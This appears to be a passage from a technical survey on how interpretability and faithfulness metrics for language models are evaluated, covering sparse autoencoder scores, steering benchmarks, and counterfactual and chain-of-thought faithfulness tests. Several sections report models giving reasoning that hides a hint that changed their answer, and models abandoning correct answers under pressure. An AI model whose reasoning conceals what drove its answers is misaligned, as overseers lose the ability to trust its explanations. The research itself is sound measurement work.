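To ablate a feature, the tester sets its activation to zero, decodes the features back into a vector, and runs the rest of the model from that vector. Because the reconstruction x̂ never quite equals the original *x*, Karvonen and colleagues add the reconstruction error back in some of their tests, so that only the chosen features change. To steer with a feature, the tester adds a multiple of its direction, or holds its activation at a fixed value, while the model writes.

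Four scores are common:

- Reconstruction error is the squared distance between *x* and x̂. It ignores the model's output.
- Loss recovered is (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀). *H* is the model's normal cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln of the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. H* is the loss with x̂ in place of *x*, and H₀ is the loss with zeros there.
- KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with and without the replacement.
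- Next-token shift is the change in the logit or probability of certain tokens when the tester intervenes on one feature.

The first score can easily rank sets of features differently from the others. Suppose one set misses a part of *x* with length 3 that has no effect on the output, and another misses a part with length 1 that adds 2 logits to the right answer. The squared errors are 9 and 1, so the second set scores better, but only the first preserves the answer.

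Loss recovered also makes differences look small. GPT-2 Small has a loss of about 3.14 on ordinary web text. If replacing the activations with zeros raised the loss to 10, a set of features that added 0.145 to the loss would score 97.9%, and one that added half as much would score 98.9%.

### Training on outputs instead of activations

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to train a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small. The first minimised reconstruction error. The second instead minimised the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the autoencoder. The third minimised that KL divergence together with the reconstruction error at later layers. All three also penalised active features. The table shows three autoencoders from the middle of the model that raise its loss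 by similar amounts.

| Trained to minimise | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and later reconstruction error | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on KL divergence does better when the outcome is the model's output, needing fewer than half as many active features for the same loss, but clearly worse when the outcome is how well activations at later layers match the original ones. Two runs with different random seeds also learned quite different features. The autoencoder may therefore produce the right output through computations the original model doesn't use, much like the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues found in their patching experiment. Adding reconstruction error at later layers to the training loss largely solved both problems,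 although both new kinds of autoencoder took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

Braun and colleagues ask whether Goodhart's law applies to their method, since it trains on a measure of quality. They answer that this measure is the right thing to optimise because an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible. Their results show a limit to that answer, since two autoencoders with almost the same loss can imply different computations inside the model.

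### Do the usual scores predict practical performance?

Researchers have mostly compared new sparse autoencoder designs by how much loss they recover for a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this measure predicts performance on other metrics. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight metrics.

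With fewer than 100 active features per token on Gemma, BatchTopK recovered the most loss of the seven designs. Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow features together, came fifth. But within the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, Matryoshka was best on five of the eight metrics. One of these, RAVEL, measures whether an intervention can change one fact without changing related ones, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Another measures absorption, in which a feature such as "starts with S" doesn't activate on some words that start with S because more specific features activate instead.

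The original ReLU design recovered the least loss, but with more than 200 active features it was the best at capturing a known concept in a single feature. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered for every design, but it worsened absorption for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. A researcher who relied on loss recovered would choose the largest autoencoder and might get features that separate concepts less cleanly.

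These results show that loss recovered is a poor guide to the other metrics, but most of those metrics don't involve text the model writes either. Three of the five that Matryoshka did best on use small classifiers trained on the model's activations, without running the rest of the model. The unlearning test comes closer to measuring behaviour, because it suppresses features linked to dangerous biology and measures the model's accuracy on questions about that subject and on unrelated ones. The old ReLU design did about as well as the newer ones on this test. But Gemma-2-2B performed well enough to be tested on only one set of questions, so this is weak evidence that the designs are equally useful.

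Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka's advantage at removing an unwanted association from a classifier disappeared on Pythia. The metrics may also be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits six evaluations of this kind, because a noisy metric will give higher scores to changes that aren't improvements. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the audit relies on properties that any good metric should have.

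### Judging features by the text they produce

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, scored methods on finished responses. Using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models, they tested how well each method could detect a concept in a passage and steer the model to include it in replies to ordinary instructions. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions, chose the best strength using five and reported results on the other five.

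Another language model graded each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. For example, a reply that repeats the concept fluently but ignores the instruction gets 2, 0 and 2, and scores 0 instead of the 1.33 that an ordinary average would give. Stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions, but in later layers it generally increased the presence of the concept, so grading only the concept would have favoured much stronger steering.

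The table shows results for some of the methods, averaged over the four layers. Detection is the probability that a method scores a passage with the concept higher than one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
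| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It had the best detection score, but prompting was far better at steering. The linear probe, a classifier trained on activations, had a detection score close behind but was worse than sparse features at steering. Choosing sparse features by how well they detect the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve their steering. Knowing what activates a feature was therefore little help in predicting how it affects what the model writes.

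Training to raise the likelihood of example text may not make a model write similar text. The supervised steering vector was trained to maximise the probability of example responses that contained the concept, yet it was the worst at producing such text. LoReFT was trained on the same kind of objective and came second, so the objective alone can't explain the steering vector's poor result.

Wu, Arora and colleagues also counted how often each method beat sparse features on a concept, and all twelve steering methods ranked in the same order by win rate as by mean score. Prompting won 94.5% of the time, and difference in means won 58.7% of the time.

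### Can a next-token score pick the right features?

Sparse features may have done badly because the benchmark used the wrong ones. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make the model write particular words. They convert each feature's direction into token scores and take the top 20 tokens. Then they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. If *r* is the rank of the likeliest of those 20 tokens, *p* its probability and *V* the size of the vocabulary, they compute

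P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is *P* with steering minus *P* without it. The first factor in *P* is almost 1 for any token near the top of the ranking, so for those tokens the score is essentially the rise in probability, measured at one position.

Two of their examples show the difference. A feature from layer 22 of Gemma has "hair" among its top tokens and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. A feature from layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an output score close to zero. At high strength, it made the model write "school" over and over.

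Removing features with low output scores roughly doubled the number of times a feature's top tokens appeared in each generated text, from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. The two measures would partly agree anyway, because both count the same 20 tokens. AxBench provides better evidence because a separate model grades the replies. In the larger Gemma model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

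The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to the original benchmark's scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Relative to their own unfiltered results, the gains are 86% and 21%. The filtered average also excludes every concept whose feature failed the filter, so the gains don't help someone who wants to steer towards one of those concepts. Even so, a score from a single forward pass predicted which features would work in longer text. At layer 31, the filtered features beat ReFT-r1's score of 0.401, though prompting still scored more than twice as high as the filtered features.

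Later work supports the view that selection was much of the problem. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised method to select and label features, and the selected features came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested methods that steer with many features at once and found that none improved consistently as it added more of its top-ranked features. How sparse autoencoders compared with other methods thus changed considerably while the outcome variable stayed the same.

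### Multiple-choice answers and open-ended replies

Many steering studies measure success with multiple-choice questions, reporting either the probability of the answer that matches the intended behaviour or the logit difference between the two options. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) show how this can mislead in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat to accept changes to its own programming, using contrastive activation addition, which adds the average difference between activations on desirable and undesirable answers. The steered model authorised a change when asked to choose between authorising and refusing it, but when asked the same question without options, it replied that it could not change its speech patterns without proper authorisation.

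A single reply can also miss an effect that is visible in the probabilities. In another example, the researchers steered the model towards short-term thinking and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The prompt ended "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the", and the model continued with "latter option", so the steering seemed to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and words that clearly favour the short term had a combined probability of about 0.56, compared with at most 0.04 before steering. The problem was judging by one reply, since a tester who sampled a hundred continuations would have seen the change in the text.

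Pres and colleagues propose a measure that falls between the two. GPT-4 writes one reply that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite, and the tester measures how steering changes the log-likelihood of each. For short-term thinking, on the quarter of examples where the unsteered model was least inclined towards the behaviour, steering lowered the log-likelihood of the matching replies by 0.02 and that of the opposite replies by 0.05. Looking only at the difference between these changes would count this as a success, although steering made the desired replies less likely. Pres and colleagues conclude that contrastive activation addition works less well than earlier reports suggested. Their measure still scores replies that GPT-4 wrote, which the steered model might never produce.

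*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) grades free-form replies instead. It fixes the steering strength in advance, then compares replies steered towards a behaviour, replies steered away from it and unsteered replies to the same prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol graded 828 replies for sycophancy, refusal or hallucination without being told how each had been steered. For sycophancy, the grades followed the direction of steering more strongly on prompts about language technology than on political prompts, a difference that a single average over both topics would have hidden.

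### When the first token and the written answer disagree

To score a multiple-choice question, the tester normally compares the log-probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and so on as the first token of the reply, and takes the most likely letter as the model's answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared these answers with what six chat models wrote. The table gives the results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects.

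| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

The models rank in the same order on both outcomes, so either is enough to identify the best model. The two outcomes disagree much more on individual questions. Mistral 7B v0.1's answers differed between them on 15% of the questions, but its two accuracy figures are less than a percentage point apart because most of the differences cancel out. On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch rate for Llama 2 7B reached 66.2%.

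Some replies opened with a phrase like "Sure", and others refused to answer. The prompt could also distort the first token. When the instructions included an example ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's most likely first letter was "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread much more evenly across the options. Asking the model to begin with a letter reduced the mismatch between first tokens and written answers for most models but didn't remove it. In a follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were less sensitive than first-token answers to changes in the question's wording and format, except in a model whose first tokens already matched its text.

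Faithfulness tests on individual questions are vulnerable to this problem. If a component shifts the logits of "A" and "B" in a model that is about to write "Sure", the tester may be explaining a preference that never appears in the output. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend checking whether the answer letter is more likely than every other token in the vocabulary, which should catch most such cases. These six models date from 2023. Newer models may follow formatting instructions better, but many also reason at length before answering, which puts the first token further from the answer.

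### Locating a mechanism and acting on it

Researchers often try to confirm that they have found the right component by changing it and checking that the model behaves differently. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines this practice for factual knowledge. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, finds where restoring an activation brings back a fact, and an editing method then rewrites the weights there to make the model state a new fact. The paper argues that a successful edit doesn't show that the component was necessary, that it was the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the tracing signal is stronger. It compares the tracing signal with editing success and shows that editing can work better at locations that tracing doesn't pick out.

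This makes sense if the two experiments test different things. Tracing looks for the activations that carry the existing fact, whereas an edit only has to get a new fact into the output. Since a later layer can override information from an earlier one, a successful edit is weak evidence about where the original fact was.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for circuits in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their software, CircuitKIT, finds a circuit and uses its importance scores to decide which parts of a model to remove, compress or retrain. In one study, they removed the 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's attention heads and MLP components that each method ranked lowest, then tested the model on yes-or-no reading questions. They also measured perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) on ordinary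 text. The intact model had an accuracy of 75.5% and a perplexity of 11.

| Ranking method | Share of accuracy kept | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor (estimated effect on loss) | 102.7% | 93.6 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 156.2 |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% | 56.0 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 90.0 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 35.5 |
| Random | 51.9% | 340,000 |
| Size of weights | 50.1% | 3,335 |

Keeping half the accuracy here means answering about 38% of yes-or-no questions correctly, which is worse than random guessing. EAP-IG, which did well on the circuit benchmark in the previous section, kept little more than half the accuracy on the reading task but had the best perplexity. So the two downstream outcomes also rank methods differently. Across ten ranking methods, those whose circuits were more faithful in a patching test tended to keep less accuracy (rank correlation −0.78).

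That correlation comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues report that its sign changes on other tasks. The intervention changed along with the outcome, because the patching test replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from another prompt, while pruning sets components to zero. In a separate study of compression, which stored less important components at lower precision, faithfulness measured by zeroing predicted accuracy (+0.73), but faithfulness measured by patching did not significantly predict it (+0.23).

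An experiment on refusals shows that changing the intervention can greatly change the result, even when the outcome variable stays the same. Seth and colleagues found a circuit for refusing harmful requests in a small Qwen model and scored it by the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes". When they replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from harmless requests, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. When they set everything outside the circuit to zero instead, the score fell to −1.55, which favors complying.

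A third study retrained only the 30% of the model that a method ranked highest. Averaged over 16 combinations of method and model, accuracy was no better than after retraining a random 30% (a difference of −0.001).

### Control or faithfulness?

One objection to all these behavioural tests is that they measure how useful something is for controlling a model, which is different from faithfulness. Much of the evidence supports this objection. Prompting was the best way to steer, and a prompt doesn't describe anything inside the model. Random selection worked as well as a circuit for choosing what to retrain, and editing a fact can succeed away from the place where tracing locates it. In each case the behaviour changed as intended without a correct account of the mechanism.

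A feature can also fail as a means of control even though its explanation is accurate. The "primary" feature made the model write "school", as it would if the previous word had been "primary". A judge looking for the concept "primary" would mark this as a failure, but it is the expected result if the feature records the previous word. Behaviour like this can be evidence of faithfulness, provided the tester works out in advance what the explanation predicts.

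The main reply to the objection is that many explanations are claims about behaviour. Suppose someone claims that a feature makes a chatbot flatter its users. If hundreds of sampled replies are just as flattering after the feature is removed, that is evidence against the claim, even if the removal lowered the logit of "brilliant". Backup components might have compensated, but then the feature isn't needed for the flattery. The reply doesn't apply to the narrower claim that a feature raises the logit of "brilliant", which can be tested by measuring that logit alone.

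The reply also applies better to removing features than to steering with them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that steering a few features can change behaviour even when the model spreads a concept over many, whereas zeroing features removes the concept only if the tester has found every feature that carries it. Steering can also use strengths that the model would rarely, if ever, reach by itself. Arad and colleagues compute their output score by adding ten times the largest feature activation on the prompt. This can show what a feature can do without showing that it does so in normal use.

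## Should written explanations be tested against changed answers or shifted probabilities?

A language model can also explain its answer in words, as a chatbot does when a user asks it why. A written explanation doesn't score each word of the question, so a tester can't simply delete the three most important words. In most tests, the tester instead changes the question, checks whether the model's answer changes, and then checks whether the explanation mentions what was changed in the question. As with heat maps, the tester can count an answer as changed when the top answer is different or when the probabilities shift.

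### The Counterfactual Test

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the Counterfactual Test:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Insert a word into the question and ask for a new answer and an explanation.
3. If the top answer is the same as before, drop the case.
4. If the top answer has changed, look for the inserted word in the new explanation. The explanation is unfaithful if it leaves the word out.

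The score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations omit, so lower is better.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Llama 2 models in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. In one example, the 70B model is given the sentence "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses" and must classify the statement "The horses are scrawny". It assigns "neutral" (neither implied nor ruled out) a probability of 75%. When the tester adds the word "joyous" to describe the horses, the model assigns "contradiction" a probability of 94% and explains that joyous horses are not scrawny. This explanation passes the test because it mentions the added word.

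Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, describe a failure by Qwen2.5-72B. The model judged whether a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building implies that the man is outdoors. Changing "building" to "greyish building" moved the model from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment", but the model's explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

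The measured rate of unfaithful explanations depends on whether the tester divides by all inputs or only by those whose answer changed. Atanasova and colleagues compared random adjectives and adverbs with words chosen by a trained editor. The editor's words changed more answers, but when a random word changed an answer, the explanation was more likely to omit it. Random words therefore produced a higher rate of unfaithful explanations among changed answers, while the editor's words produced a higher rate among all inputs. With both kinds of word combined, up to 59% of inputs had an unfaithful explanation. The four types of model scored similarly, with no consistent ranking.

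Researchers still use this form of the test. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for example, uses it to judge whether a model's revised explanations are better than its first ones.

### Correlating mentions with probability shifts

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues made two objections to the Counterfactual Test. One was that it measures only whether the answer changes, not how much its probability shifts. A word that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can change the decision and count as influential, while a word that raises it from 1% to 49% counts as having no influence, even though the shift is 24 times as large.

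The other objection is that a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation. Such an explanation contains every inserted word, including those that made no difference, so readers can't tell from it which ones mattered.

Their replacement, the Correlational Counterfactual Test, keeps every insertion and measures its effect by total variation distance. The score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word:

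score = (mean distance when mentioned − mean distance when not mentioned) / SD × √(m(1 − m))

where SD is the standard deviation of all the distances and *m* is the share of insertions that the explanations mention. A score of 0 means that mentions carry no information about influence. Because a mention is yes or no while the distance is graded, even an ideal explanation usually scores below 1.

Siegel and colleagues used three datasets. They showed each model 20 solved examples with explanations written by people, which the model imitated. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered before explaining.

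| Dataset | Task | Unfaithful on the Counterfactual Test | Correlational score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | Choose one of five answers to a common-sense question | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI | Judge whether one text implies or contradicts another | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE | Find which of two sentences violates common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA goes from best to worst. The human explanations for this dataset are long and discuss the wrong options as well as the right one, so a model that imitates them repeats most of the words in the question, including most of the influential ones.

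The choice of test affected comparisons between models less than comparisons between datasets. Both tests ranked the three Llama 2 models in the same order on all three datasets when the models answered before explaining, but the rankings differed on two of the datasets when the models explained first.

The choice of distance measure also made little difference. Siegel and colleagues chose total variation distance over KL divergence because it gives less weight to shifts between very small probabilities. When they tried Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, e-SNLI still scored higher than ECQA and ComVE.

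### What did the probabilities add?

Unlike the original test, the correlational test uses probabilities and counts insertions that did not flip the answer. In 2025, Siegel and colleagues separated these two changes with an intermediate version, the phi-CCT, which correlates whether the explanation mentions the insertion with whether the answer flipped.

| Test | Measure of influence | Insertions it counts |
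|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Test | Flip | Only those that flip the answer |
| phi-CCT | Flip | All |
| Correlational Counterfactual Test | Total variation distance | All |

They ran all three tests on open models, as part of a study of 75 models from 13 families. For each dataset they used 20,000 insertions, filtered to keep the 5% that read most naturally. Across all combinations of dataset, model and prompt, phi-CCT scores accounted for 92% of the variance in the probability-based scores, while scores from the original test accounted for only 9%. Nearly all of the difference between the 2024 test and the original therefore came from counting the words that did not change the answer.

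An invented example shows why these words matter so much. Suppose that, for each of two models, 10 of 100 inserted words flip the answer. The first model's explanations mention 9 of those 10 words and 81 of the other 90. The second model's explanations mention 7 of the 10 and 9 of the 90. The Counterfactual Test favours the first model, rating it 10% unfaithful against 30% for the second. The phi-CCT favours the second model, scoring it 0.49 and the first 0, because the first mentions 90% of words whether or not they flip the answer. Both tests use flips, so the reversed ranking is not caused by measuring probabilities.

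Cases like the move from 1% to 49% were rare in these experiments. Most insertions barely changed the probabilities, and many of the rest moved them almost all the way from one answer to another. When nearly every distance is close to 0 or 1, measuring total variation distance gives almost the same result as checking whether the answer flipped. Instruction tuning tends to push probabilities towards 0 and 1, so Siegel and colleagues considered whether it was responsible for this pattern, but the R² was just as high, at 0.94, among models without it.

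Two similar models could still rank in a different order on the two measures, despite an R² of 0.92 across such varied settings. The agreement may also be weaker for interventions that often shift probabilities by moderate amounts, as facts about patients did in the medical allocation study described earlier. Siegel and colleagues find probabilities useful for studying single examples because they show whether a decision was confident or borderline. For overall scores, they recommend the phi-CCT as a direct substitute, partly because it also works on models that return only text.

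Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that many of these tests check only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, because they ignore its inner workings. Siegel and colleagues replied in 2024 that if an inserted word changes the output, the tester has learned that the model's reasoning depends on that word. This reply applies equally to changed answers and shifted probabilities. Because the two measures gave such similar results, using probabilities is unlikely to turn a consistency test into a test of faithfulness.

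### Allowing for long explanations and rare flips

A correlation has a weakness of its own, because it depends on how often the insertions flip the answer. Let *t* be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, *f* the share of other words that they mention, and *k* the number of flips divided by the number of non-flips. Siegel and colleagues derive

phi-CCT = √k (t − f) / √[(tk + f)((1 − t)k + 1 − f)]

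On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. Suppose a tester asks a model for short explanations and then for long ones, and measures these rates:

| Explanations | Influential words mentioned (t) | Other words mentioned (f) | phi-CCT if 1.4% flip | phi-CCT if 50% flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 5% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Long | 80% | 30% | 0.13 | 0.50 |

Short explanations score better when answers rarely flip, and long ones score better when flips are common, even though the explanations are the same in both cases. When nearly all words are uninfluential, mentioning too many of them lowers the score more than missing a few influential ones. Siegel and colleagues saw this with Qwen2.5-72B, which appeared more faithful when they asked it to be concise.

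Their solution is F-AUROC. They ask the model for explanations at five lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot *t* against *f* for each. F-AUROC is the area of the smallest convex shape that contains these points and the corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0). It ranges from 0.5, when the model's mentions are unrelated to influence, to 1. For the invented model above, with just two lengths, it is 0.79. The proportion of flips doesn't enter the calculation, but rarer flips make the estimate of *t* noisier.

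F-AUROC can also show when two models differ only in how much they write. Models with and without instruction tuning often fell at different points on the same curve, so one mentioned more influential words only because it mentioned more words overall. Larger models in the same family had better curves. All the metrics in the study rose with a model's accuracy on the task, F-AUROC most consistently.

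It doesn't answer the objection about thresholds. A word that raises an answer's probability from 1% to 49% still counts as uninfluential, and an explanation that mentions it scores lower. All these tests also detect mentions crudely, by searching for the inserted word or its stem. The search misses synonyms and gives credit to an explanation that calls the word irrelevant.

### Altering the reasoning itself

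Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A tester can alter this reasoning without changing the question to see whether the answer depends on it. This does not test whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, because a model might use its written steps but omit a hint that led it to them.

*CASE* (2026) gives formulas for two such tests. The filler-token test replaces the whole chain with "…" and counts how often the answer changes:

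score = (1/M) Σ 1[answer with filler ≠ original answer], summing over M questions

Early answering instead cuts the chain off at successive points and checks whether the model already gives its final answer at each point. *CASE* defines both tests in terms of the model's top answer.

*LIFT* (2025) replaces one step of the reasoning and records how much the log-probability of the original answer drops. It measures this drop both when the model rewrites the later steps and when they are kept as they were. The drop is usually larger when the model rewrites them. If the last step works out the answer, changing an earlier step while keeping the last one has almost no effect. The same outcome variable can therefore make a step look essential or unnecessary, depending on whether the model rewrites the steps after it.

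Counting flips can also hide where a model failed. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studies reasoning models that give in to pressure and change a correct answer. Sometimes the reasoning itself goes wrong, and sometimes it reaches the right answer but the model then writes a different one. A flip rate counts these as the same failure, although they need different remedies. The paper therefore recommends recording the state of the reasoning together with the final answer.

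*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses flips, cases where a hint changes the model's answer, to judge another metric. The researchers took maths problems that Llama and Qwen models had got wrong and asked them again with a hint at the right answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer without referring to the hint in its reasoning. A standard score called soft faithfulness was worse than chance at separating these cases from genuine reasoning, at 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen, and the paper concludes that the score ranks them in the wrong direction. The paper also notes that a flip shows that the sampled answer was different with the hint, but not that the model chose its answer first and made up the reasoning afterwards.

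### Near-zero scores and ties

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) compared yes-or-no and continuous versions of four chain-of-thought tests. They needed pairs of explanations in which one was known to be more faithful, so they gave a model false facts, in most experiments by stating them in the prompt. One version of the model might be given the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

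They scored each test by its diagnosticity, extending the measure that Chan and colleagues had used for attribution metrics:

D = (1/N) Σ 1[score of faithful explanation > score of unfaithful explanation], summing over N pairs

Each test has a yes-or-no version, which records whether the answer changes, and a continuous version, which records how far the prediction score moves. The adding-mistakes test inserts an error into the reasoning. The paraphrasing test rewords the reasoning, which should not change the answer. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with yes-or-no results before the slash and continuous results after it.

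| Test | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.030 / 0.752 | 0.014 / 0.501 | 0.082 / 0.468 | 0.060 / 0.490 |
| Filler tokens | 0.008 / 0.824 | 0.004 / 0.554 | 0.047 / 0.432 | 0.050 / 0.515 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.074 / 0.493 | 0.082 / 0.580 | 0.150 / 0.579 | 0.085 / 0.440 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.278 / 0.561 | 0.025 / 0.561 | 0.186 / 0.609 | 0.050 / 0.510 |

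The continuous version does better in all 16 comparisons, and Zaman and Srivastava present this as the first empirical confirmation, across several metrics and tasks, that continuous scores are better. But the strict inequality counts ties as failures, the same problem that lowered the top-token flip's score in Chan and colleagues' study. If replacing the reasoning with filler leaves the answer unchanged for both explanations, both score 0 and the pair counts as a failure for the test.

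The 0.008 for filler tokens means that the faithful explanation scored higher in 0.8% of pairs. The other 99.2% include both ties and pairs in which the unfaithful explanation scored higher, and the published figures don't separate them. For example, if the unfaithful explanation scored higher in 0.4% of pairs, the test was right in two-thirds of the pairs that weren't tied, and counting each tie as half a success would give 0.502. If there were no ties, the test would have been wrong in 99.2% of pairs, which is implausible because the score has only two values.

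Ties also change the score expected from random guessing. Suppose a meaningless yes-or-no test gives each explanation a 1 with probability *q*, independently. The faithful explanation wins only if it gets 1 and the other gets 0, which happens with probability *q*(1 − *q*). This is at most 0.25, and about 0.01 when *q* is 0.01. A meaningless continuous test almost never ties, so it scores 0.5. The baseline of 0.5 that Zaman and Srivastava use is therefore appropriate only for continuous tests. A rise from 0.05 to 0.5 could come entirely from breaking ties at random.

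Eleven of the 16 continuous scores exceed 0.5, but usually by little. The clear exceptions are early answering and filler tokens on fact-checking, which scored 0.752 and 0.824. In those two tests, the probabilities carried information about faithfulness that answer flips did not. But with Gemma-2-9B, the same tests scored 0.416 and 0.280 on the same task. The 0.280 is worse than it looks beside a yes-or-no score of 0.008. Continuous scores rarely tie, so 0.280 means the unfaithful explanation scored higher in most pairs.

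The Counterfactual Test scored exactly 0.000 on all four tasks with both models, probably because the experiment always gives both explanations in a pair the same score. The researchers wrote the explanations in advance, so neither is likely to mention a randomly inserted word. The model's answer comes before the explanation and doesn't depend on it. Measuring the probability shift instead of whether the answer changes would not break the tie, because the shift would also be the same for both explanations.

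Zaman and Srivastava also checked whether the false facts had taken effect, by testing whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the model than the other one. For the analogies, this was true in fewer than half of the pairs, so the results in the analogies column may be weak evidence about faithfulness. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately would make the rest of the table much easier to interpret.

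### When KL divergence reverses two models

Probability-based measures can also disagree with one another. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compares Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on difficult science questions. The researchers added a hint to each question and kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Four other language models then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen and 54.3% for DeepSeek.

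The paper then checks which measures put Qwen ahead without using these judgements:

- Entropy is how uncertain a separate model remains about the answer after it reads only the reasoning. It was lower for Qwen, as expected.
- Gradient measures compare how sensitive the answer is to the words of the question and to the words of the reasoning. Qwen's answers depended more on the reasoning, again as expected.
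- KL-Nec is the paper's KL measure from earlier, which hides the reasoning. It should be larger for the more faithful model, but it was significantly smaller for Qwen.

One possible reason is that the hint is in the question. Suppose a model says it is following the hint and gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.99. If it would have given that answer 0.60 from the question alone, hiding the reasoning produces a KL divergence of only 0.46. If it would have given the answer 0.05, the divergence is 2.91. Even when the model reports the hint honestly, KL-Nec therefore depends heavily on how it would have answered without reasoning.

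The paper also found that a companion measure, which hides the question but leaves the reasoning visible while the model answers, became erratic when the model was almost certain of its answer. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability close to 1, and hiding the question lowers this to either 0.001 or 0.00001. The KL divergence is about 6.9 in the first case and 11.5 in the second, although the top answer flips in both and the total variation distance is nearly the same.

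The comparison is too small to show that the entropy and gradient measures are reliable. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. KL-Nec also tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning, while the judges assessed whether the reasoning discloses use of the hint. Two models could rank in opposite orders on these properties even if both were measured accurately.

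### Rewarding models for mentioning what changed their answers

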